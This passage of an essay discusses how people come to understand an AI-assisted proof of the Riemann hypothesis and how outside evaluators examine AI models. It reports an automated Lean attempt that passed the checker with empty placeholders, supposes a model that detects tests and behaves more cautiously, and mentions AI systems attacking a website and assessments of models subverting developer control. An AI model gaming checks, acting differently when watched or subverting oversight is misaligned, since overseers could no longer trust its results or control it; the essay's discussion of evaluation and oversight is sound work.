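$$G(y) = \sum_{n \le y} \Lambda(n)\Big(\frac{y}{n} - 1\Big) - y\log y + (1+\gamma)\,y,$$

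where $\gamma$ is a constant, about 0.577. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, $G(y)$ stays within about $0.046\sqrt{y}$ of $\log 2\pi$, which is 1.838. When $y$ is 10, for instance, $G(y)$ is 1.861, a difference of 0.02, and the limit is 0.15. A zero with real part 0.6 would instead make $G(y)$ swing up and down by amounts that grow like $y^{0.6}$. By the time $y$ reaches $10^{20}$, $y^{0.6}$ is a hundred times $\sqrt{y}$.

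The proof has three stages:

1. Number theory shows that certain combinations of these sums never rise much above $\sqrt{y}$ on long stretches of numbers, from some $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$, which occur arbitrarily far out.
2. Analysis shows that any zero with real part above 1/2 would push the combination higher than this somewhere on such a stretch. There is therefore no such zero.
3. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs every zero with real part below 1/2 with one above it, so there are none below either.

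The second and third stages use well-understood methods, and a mathematician can follow them completely while taking the first on trust. The first stage is the difficult one. It uses chains of theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. A chain for numbers up to $x$ has about $\sqrt{x}$ links, or about a thousand if $x$ is a million.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote a guide to the proof, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The first version, on 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide deduces the hypothesis from a main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, but it does not prove any of them outright. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a much shorter derivation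 in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but it also leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. Both accounts rely on the Lean code for the steps that nobody has yet written out for human readers.

The day before, Jack Thorne had lectured on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Eleven days after the release, mathematicians could lecture on the proof but could not yet give a complete exposition of it.

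The third premise depends partly on whether the missing part needs new concepts or only patience. Tao had said in March that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, and compares it to the chess computer Deep Blue, which won by searching deeper than people can. Zador isn't a mathematician and produced the atlas by automatic analysis. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to explanations of the proof's "new ideas". Both could be right, since joining a thousand theta lifts in a chain may be a new idea built from existing concepts, much like AlphaZero's plans in chess. If so, people can in principle understand the proof with concepts some of them already have, but few specialists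 know all the areas it draws on.

### From a checked proof to an understood one

These cases suggest a rough sequence. People first confirm that a proof is correct and that it proves the intended statement. They then shorten it, divide it into parts, and find out which parts they can take on trust for now. Next, someone writes an account that others can follow from beginning to end. Finally, mathematicians use the proof's ideas on other problems, which is the best evidence that they have understood those ideas.

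| Step | Riemann hypothesis | An earlier proof |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that it is correct | About a day | Fermat's Last Theorem: nearly two years from announcement to published proof, including a year to repair a gap |
| Shorten it | 5 days | Four-colour theorem: 21 years to a simpler computer proof |
| Write a complete account for people | Unfinished after two weeks | Poincaré conjecture: over three years from the first preprint to full accounts by other mathematicians |
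| Use the ideas elsewhere | Too early to tell | Fermat's Last Theorem: other number theorists extended the method within a few years |

AI has accelerated the first two steps. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard began a five-year project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Fukui, Claude completed a formal proof in eleven days in September 2026, largely without help. AI also wrote much of the first draft of the account for human readers, since hardly anyone could write 164 pages of mathematics in a day without it. But people still have to read those pages, and nobody has shown that they now read much faster.

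When AI speeds up formalisation, it can remove an opportunity to learn. In December 2020 Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a theorem he was not completely sure of, and they finished in July 2022. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says he asked them to "validate and clarify" the proof. People wrote the formal version themselves, and Scholze later reported that the work had taught him what made his argument succeed. If an AI system does all of the formalising, people may find out that a proof is correct without learning why it works.

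How mathematicians come to understand a proof made with AI depends on which parts of the work they leave to the AI. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist with no training in the proof assistant Lean, had written a long manuscript meant to prove that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted the proof and suggested formalising it. AI agents did most of the typing, which saved months of labour, but to formalise the last step Fukui had to state separately a claim that the manuscript had passed over. Fukui then saw that the manuscript had never proved it.

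### Two readings of the same events

The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage welcomed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (RH). *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) argues that a proof once could not exist unless its author understood it, but that this is no longer true. The post likens Alpöge to someone who has found a book containing a proof, which mathematicians can all try to read. "Now the work on RH can begin," it concludes. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Persiflage asks whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash instead.

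The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, would not call the Lean code a proof, because on their definition a proof has to be something that people can share, find intelligible and gain insight from. They acknowledge that proofs by people often contain gaps and small mistakes, but a community with the right background can fix them. Their definition doesn't make the theorem any less certain, and mathematicians can rely on the theorem in their own work today.

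A commenter on Persiflage's post replies to Conrad by citing the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that mathematicians accept although nobody understands the whole proof. The proof fills hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. The comparison is helpful but not exact, because each of those authors presumably understood the part they wrote, whereas nobody understood large parts of the Lean code when Alpöge released it.

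*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", a reference to AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol. The comparison supports both hope and doubt about whether mathematicians will understand AI proofs, since Go players have learned a great deal from stronger programs but may still not fully understand that move.

The more serious worry is that AI systems could prove theorems faster than people can understand them. Mathematicians might then understand more every year but a smaller share of what is known. They may also leave fields whose main problems they expect AI to solve, as people left foliations because of Thurston, and then nobody would remain to work through the proofs.

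One idea has already spread quickly, however. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a timeline from OpenAI's announcement of a determinant on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November. Alpöge had recognised a version of an older method by Sergei Stepanov in the OpenAI result, and wanted to apply it to the Riemann hypothesis. He therefore understood one AI system's argument well enough to see what to try next, though Claude then did much of the work. Alpöge expects the method to prove the more general Extended Riemann Hypothesis too. If mathematicians who have studied the proof can work out for themselves how to extend it, they will have understood it in a way that a proof checker cannot certify.

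## Shared understanding and the institutions behind it

A mathematician who has mastered one of the 14 components of the Riemann proof depends on colleagues for the other 13, and researchers who study a large network will have to divide the work similarly. According to the third premise, new forms of organisation are one way to extend human comprehension, so it matters whether a group can understand something that none of its members understands.

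### Knowing through other people

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never seen the evidence. They believe it because they have good reason to think that other people have. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig considers such beliefs rational, even when the believer couldn't understand the evidence. Someone who refused to depend on experts for anything would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. But a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, because learning that more people believe a claim adds nothing to the case for it.

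Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, on how often a beam of light produces a short-lived kind of particle. The team went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 events to find the 47 that counted. Building the equipment, collecting the data and analysing about a third of it took roughly 160 person-years. Hardwig observes that many authors on such a paper won't know how the team arrived at a given number in it. All 99 were experimenters, so none could have revised the theory if the result had required it.

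A safety decision about AI could have the same structure. Suppose an interpretability team finds neurons that detect signs of a test and make the model more cautious. An evaluation team knows that the model's clean safety record comes entirely from tests. A safety analyst takes both teams' word and concludes that the record is weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use. A government official takes the analyst's word and delays the release.

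Nobody in this chain has all the evidence. Hardwig thinks we must then accept one of two odd conclusions. Either people can know things without having the evidence for them, and perhaps without fully understanding them, or only the community knows them. He suggests that the second may be easier to accept, since it preserves the old principle that knowing something requires understanding it.

That solution obscures a difference in what the analyst and the official understand. The analyst can't repeat the neuron experiment, but sees how the two findings fit together and would know what to reconsider if the interpretability team withdrew its result. The official knows only the conclusion. A group without someone in the analyst's position might have both findings in separate reports and never reach the conclusion.

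### A ship's chart

*Cognition in the Wild* (1995), by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, is the best-known study of a group that thinks together. It describes how a team navigated a US Navy ship near land. Every few minutes, sailors on either side of the ship sighted landmarks and telephoned their bearings (directions in degrees) to the bridge. Another sailor wrote the bearings in a log, and a plotter drew a line on the chart for each one. The lines crossed at the ship's position. A sailor who took a bearing didn't need to know that position and couldn't have worked it out from that bearing alone. Hutchins calls this distributed cognition, because the work of finding the position is spread across several people and their instruments.

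Once, as the ship was entering harbour, its main compass failed. The crew had to use a magnetic compass and add several corrections to each bearing. After a few dozen bearings, and without anyone planning it, the plotter and the sailor who kept the log had settled into an efficient way of dividing the additions between them. Hutchins concluded that the team as a whole had found the solution before any of its members recognised it.

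This is strong evidence that a group can do intellectual work that no member does. But the team also had a chart, which combined everyone's contributions into a single point, so the plotter could see at a glance where the ship was relative to the rocks. Navigators had worked out how to combine bearings long before, so each new crew only had to learn the method.

Without something like the chart, members of a group can each know part of an explanation without anyone seeing how the parts fit together. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that followers of Osama bin Laden might be training at American flight schools. In August, agents in Minnesota arrested a flight student whose behaviour had alarmed his instructors. The CIA knew that two members of al-Qaeda had entered the country. Nobody put these facts together before the attacks of 11 September, and it would be strange to say the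 US government understood the plot because its employees knew some of these facts.

### Dividing up a network

Suppose 1,000 researchers divide a network's million labelled neurons at random, and each learns 1,000 of them. Every neuron then has a researcher who knows it, but the chance that the same researcher knows both neurons in a given pair is only about one in a thousand. For a step that uses five neurons, the chance that one researcher knows all five is about one in a trillion.

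It would be more sensible to give each person a set of neurons that work together instead. This requires the network to divide into parts with fairly separate jobs, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found problems with that at two scales. Circuits made of large components, such as whole layers of neurons, stayed much the same across examples of a task, but unrelated tasks used largely the same components. Circuits made of single neurons did differ between tasks, but they also changed between examples of the same task. An expert on one layer would therefore have to join nearly every investigation, and an expert on one set of neurons would often find that the next example used others. Some units of intermediate size may be more stable.

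A shared database could hold every label and connection, and AI agents could search it faster than any committee. We could then test the group as a whole by asking it to predict, without running the model, how the model will react to an internal change. If the group were usually right, we could reasonably say that it understood the model in de Regt's sense, even if each member needed the others. A collection of labels alone wouldn't achieve this. As Park (2026) writes in *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay on the future of mathematical expertise, "fragments are not a theory". A person, or a group small enough to talk to each other, has to be able to do what the plotter did.

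### Who may look inside

Hardwig accepts that laypeople can sometimes reasonably reject an expert's word, for instance because the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is protecting colleagues. Bias matters less among people with equal expertise, because they can test each other's arguments. But when an AI company reports that its model is safe, even the best outside researchers are in the position of laypeople unless they can examine the model.

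Independent teams can examine open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. These aren't far behind the leading models. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated its V4 model, released in April 2026, to be three to six months behind. But weights don't show how a model came to behave as it does. Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, also publishes the data and code it uses in the later stages of training. Researchers at Goodfire used these to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and try out targeted fixes, which would have been impossible with the weights alone.

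The leading American models are closed, and until recently outsiders usually tested only the final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because a model can cause harm inside the company months earlier. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't assess by testing the finished model. Publication was restricted too. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report.

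In September, after the public learned that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, assessors may receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs.

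| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | It may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | The first phase covers that one run |
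| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults | It may publish nothing about models that OpenAI hasn't released |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's new terms for outside evaluators are better than those METR had in June. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but according to Apollo it can't do so simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which Transluce accepts no payment. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought, and its full report will go to a safety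 committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will get a shorter version, but readers will know which parts they have to take on trust.

Transluce itself points out that this is still much less than an employee sees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. Von Arx also said that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. Access to employees matters because they can point out things that outsiders haven't thought to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships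 over time.

Of the four projects, only Goodfire's is mainly about reading a model's internals, and it also looks the most like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which Anthropic backs. Mowshowitz mentions a report that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more useful outside OpenAI. Even so, an assessor with one leading developer as an investor and another as a client is hardly a disinterested witness in Hardwig's sense, so other teams would need to be able to check its findings.

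### Whether another team gets the same answer

If a conclusion depends on 20 findings, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

If replication raised each finding's chance of being correct to 99 per cent, the chance that all of them are correct would rise to 82 per cent. A group whose members rely on long chains of one another's findings therefore needs more replication than a lone researcher who can check every step.

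Interpretability teams can only partly check each other's work. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applies Anthropic's method to GPT-2 Small, an open model from 2019, with a simpler activation function. This can test whether the method works on another model, but it can't confirm what Anthropic's researchers found about how their own model connects Dallas to Austin, because that model's weights are secret.

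Even teams that study the same model can disagree. Tigges and colleagues disagreed with inneratom-ai about what share of a Qwen model's active neurons the model needs. That dispute would disappear if everyone agreed on what to count.

Agreeing on a bad standard would be worse than not agreeing on one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested common quality scores for sparse autoencoders, along with automatic explanations of their features. In many settings, the results were too similar to tell a trained model from one with random weights. Several teams could have obtained the same high scores without learning anything about what training had produced. A useful standard would require each team to report results for a random network alongside those for its trained model.

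Evaluators have begun to agree on how to report the conditions of their work. Transluce will describe the terms of its work at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. No comparable standard is in general use for explanations of networks, and outsiders notice the lack when experts disagree. One researcher called Cammarata's essay a major moment in scientific history, while Jacob Hilton wrote that it gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Hardwig advises laypeople to suspend judgement if possible when experts are divided, but an official who has to approve or block a model can't do that for long.

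### People paid to explain

A group also needs its members to understand each other. In *Research Debt* (2017), Chris Olah and Shan Carter compare badly explained research to the shortcuts programmers take, which save time at first but create more work later. Poor exposition is the obvious form of this debt. *Distillation and research debt*, a post on the same subject, also mentions bad notation and ideas that nobody has properly digested.

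Authors explain an idea once, but every reader has to make the effort of understanding it. Olah and Carter describe a field of $N$ people who all follow each other's work, in which the cost to each person is roughly

$$a + bN,$$

where $a$ is the effort of explaining one's own ideas and $b$ is the effort of understanding one colleague's. With invented figures of 10 hours for $a$ and 5 for $b$, each person in a field of 100 spends 510 hours. If everyone spent twice as long on explaining and this halved the effort of understanding, the total would be 270 hours. When the cost gets too high, people protect themselves by specialising, and the field breaks up into groups that can't follow each other. For a group that has to fit the parts of a network together, that is exactly the wrong outcome.

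Explaining an idea well often means changing it, which Olah and Carter think can be as hard as discovering the idea. The work therefore requires people who understand the research deeply. Olah and Carter believed that many good researchers would enjoy this work but couldn't make a career of it because their colleagues didn't consider it a real contribution.

They helped to found the journal *Distill* to change this. 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* describes it as a journal for explaining existing results unusually clearly, although it also published new research. Its interactive articles included Carter and Nielsen's essay on augmenting intelligence and much of the early work on InceptionV1's circuits. Volunteers ran the journal, and in July 2021 its editors announced a one-year break that they said might become indefinite. They had struggled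 with burnout and were no longer sure that authors needed a journal to publish such work.

*Distill* showed that researchers would write and read such articles, but not that anyone would pay for them in the long run. Anthropic has since published similar articles about its own models. They are often very clear, but the company decides which results to explain.

Clear explanations also spread mistakes faster. Many readers learned through *Distill* about the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and Cammarata now thinks the field misread it. People who explain research for a living would need enough time and independence to test the claims they explain.

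### People able to judge

Park worries that fewer people will be able to judge such results at all. In the essay's terms, a proof is a product, which machines may increasingly manufacture, while understanding is a capacity that people acquire through years of training with others who already have it. Recorded lectures wouldn't preserve that capacity any more than videos of operations would preserve surgery.

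Park reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half, and Chicago announced a 30 per cent reduction. Congress rejected most of a proposed cut to the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American basic research, but universities had already begun to plan for less funding. A doctorate takes around five years, so most of the effect will come in the early 2030s. Rebuilding would also be slow, because fewer people could train the next generation.

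One of Park's examples is the network that adds modulo 113, which researchers could interpret only because they recognised a Fourier transform. This illustrates why training matters, but undergraduates learn this mathematics, so it doesn't show that the field needs more people with doctorates. The case for more doctorates is that nobody knows which mathematics researchers will need next. For example, OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture relied on class field towers, a part of number theory developed for quite different purposes.

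Events have already weakened one of Park's arguments. The essay describes an automated attempt to write that disproof in Lean, which failed because Lean's library lacked the number theory it needed. The system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. Park concludes that formal checking uses up human expertise instead of replacing it. By November, the Riemann proof included formal versions of many theories that the library had lacked, and Claude had done much of the work. People still had to state the hypothesis correctly, but that takes far fewer experts than writing the whole library.

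The argument about judgement still holds. A community will catch fewer empty placeholders if only a few of its members can recognise one. In Hardwig's terms, a chain of trust can end with these people. If they disappear, everyone else can still defer to someone, but that person may be deferring to a machine.

### Money, time and new institutions

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that understanding AI requires new institutions. The 99 physicists in Hardwig's example worked through universities, national laboratories and an ordinary journal. The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, relied on a method of reading DNA that Frederick Sanger had published in 1977. Engineers automated the method, governments funded the project, and it finished early. On this view, Cammarata's "rapid normal science" also needs a large budget, many machines and patience. An offer of more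 than five billion dollars for an interpretability company suggests that money isn't the main obstacle.

The genome project did need one unusual arrangement. In 1996 its leaders agreed to publish new sequences within about a day, so that no laboratory could keep its part to itself. The project produced a complete list of DNA letters but didn't explain what most of them did, and a project to label neurons would end in roughly the same place. The precedent therefore supports the view that ordinary science can identify the parts of an AI system, but it's much weaker evidence that an understanding of the whole system will follow.

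New institutions may also be too slow. OpenAI's leading model was GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and is now GPT-6. Apollo's assessment alone will take four months. Public funding can take even longer, and it may not last. Park recalls that in 1984 a committee led by Edward David, a former presidential science adviser, warned that federal support for mathematics had eroded. Funding then rose substantially but never reached the committee's targets, and the commitment faded within a decade. Assessors can partly make up for the delay by studying how a company trains and monitors its models, since those practices may outlast any one model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may still "not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

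The view that money and time are enough could be tested fairly cheaply. Several teams could work separately on the same open model and the same list of unexplained behaviours, with generous budgets. If most of them reached the same explanations, and these predicted new cases, existing science would be working. If ten times the money didn't reduce the teams' disagreements, or produced compatible fragments that nobody could combine, the case for shared standards and paid explainers would be much stronger. Half the teams could then be given an editor whose only task was to fit the findings together, to test whether those teams made better predictions.

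Evidence about access should come sooner. Special access will matter a great deal if assessors find serious faults that OpenAI's own tests missed, but less than its supporters think if they find inside closed models mainly what independent teams have already found in open ones. The worry about speed would gain support if the assessors' reports came out only after OpenAI had replaced the models they describe, or led to no changes. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January 2027, and it has said it will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.
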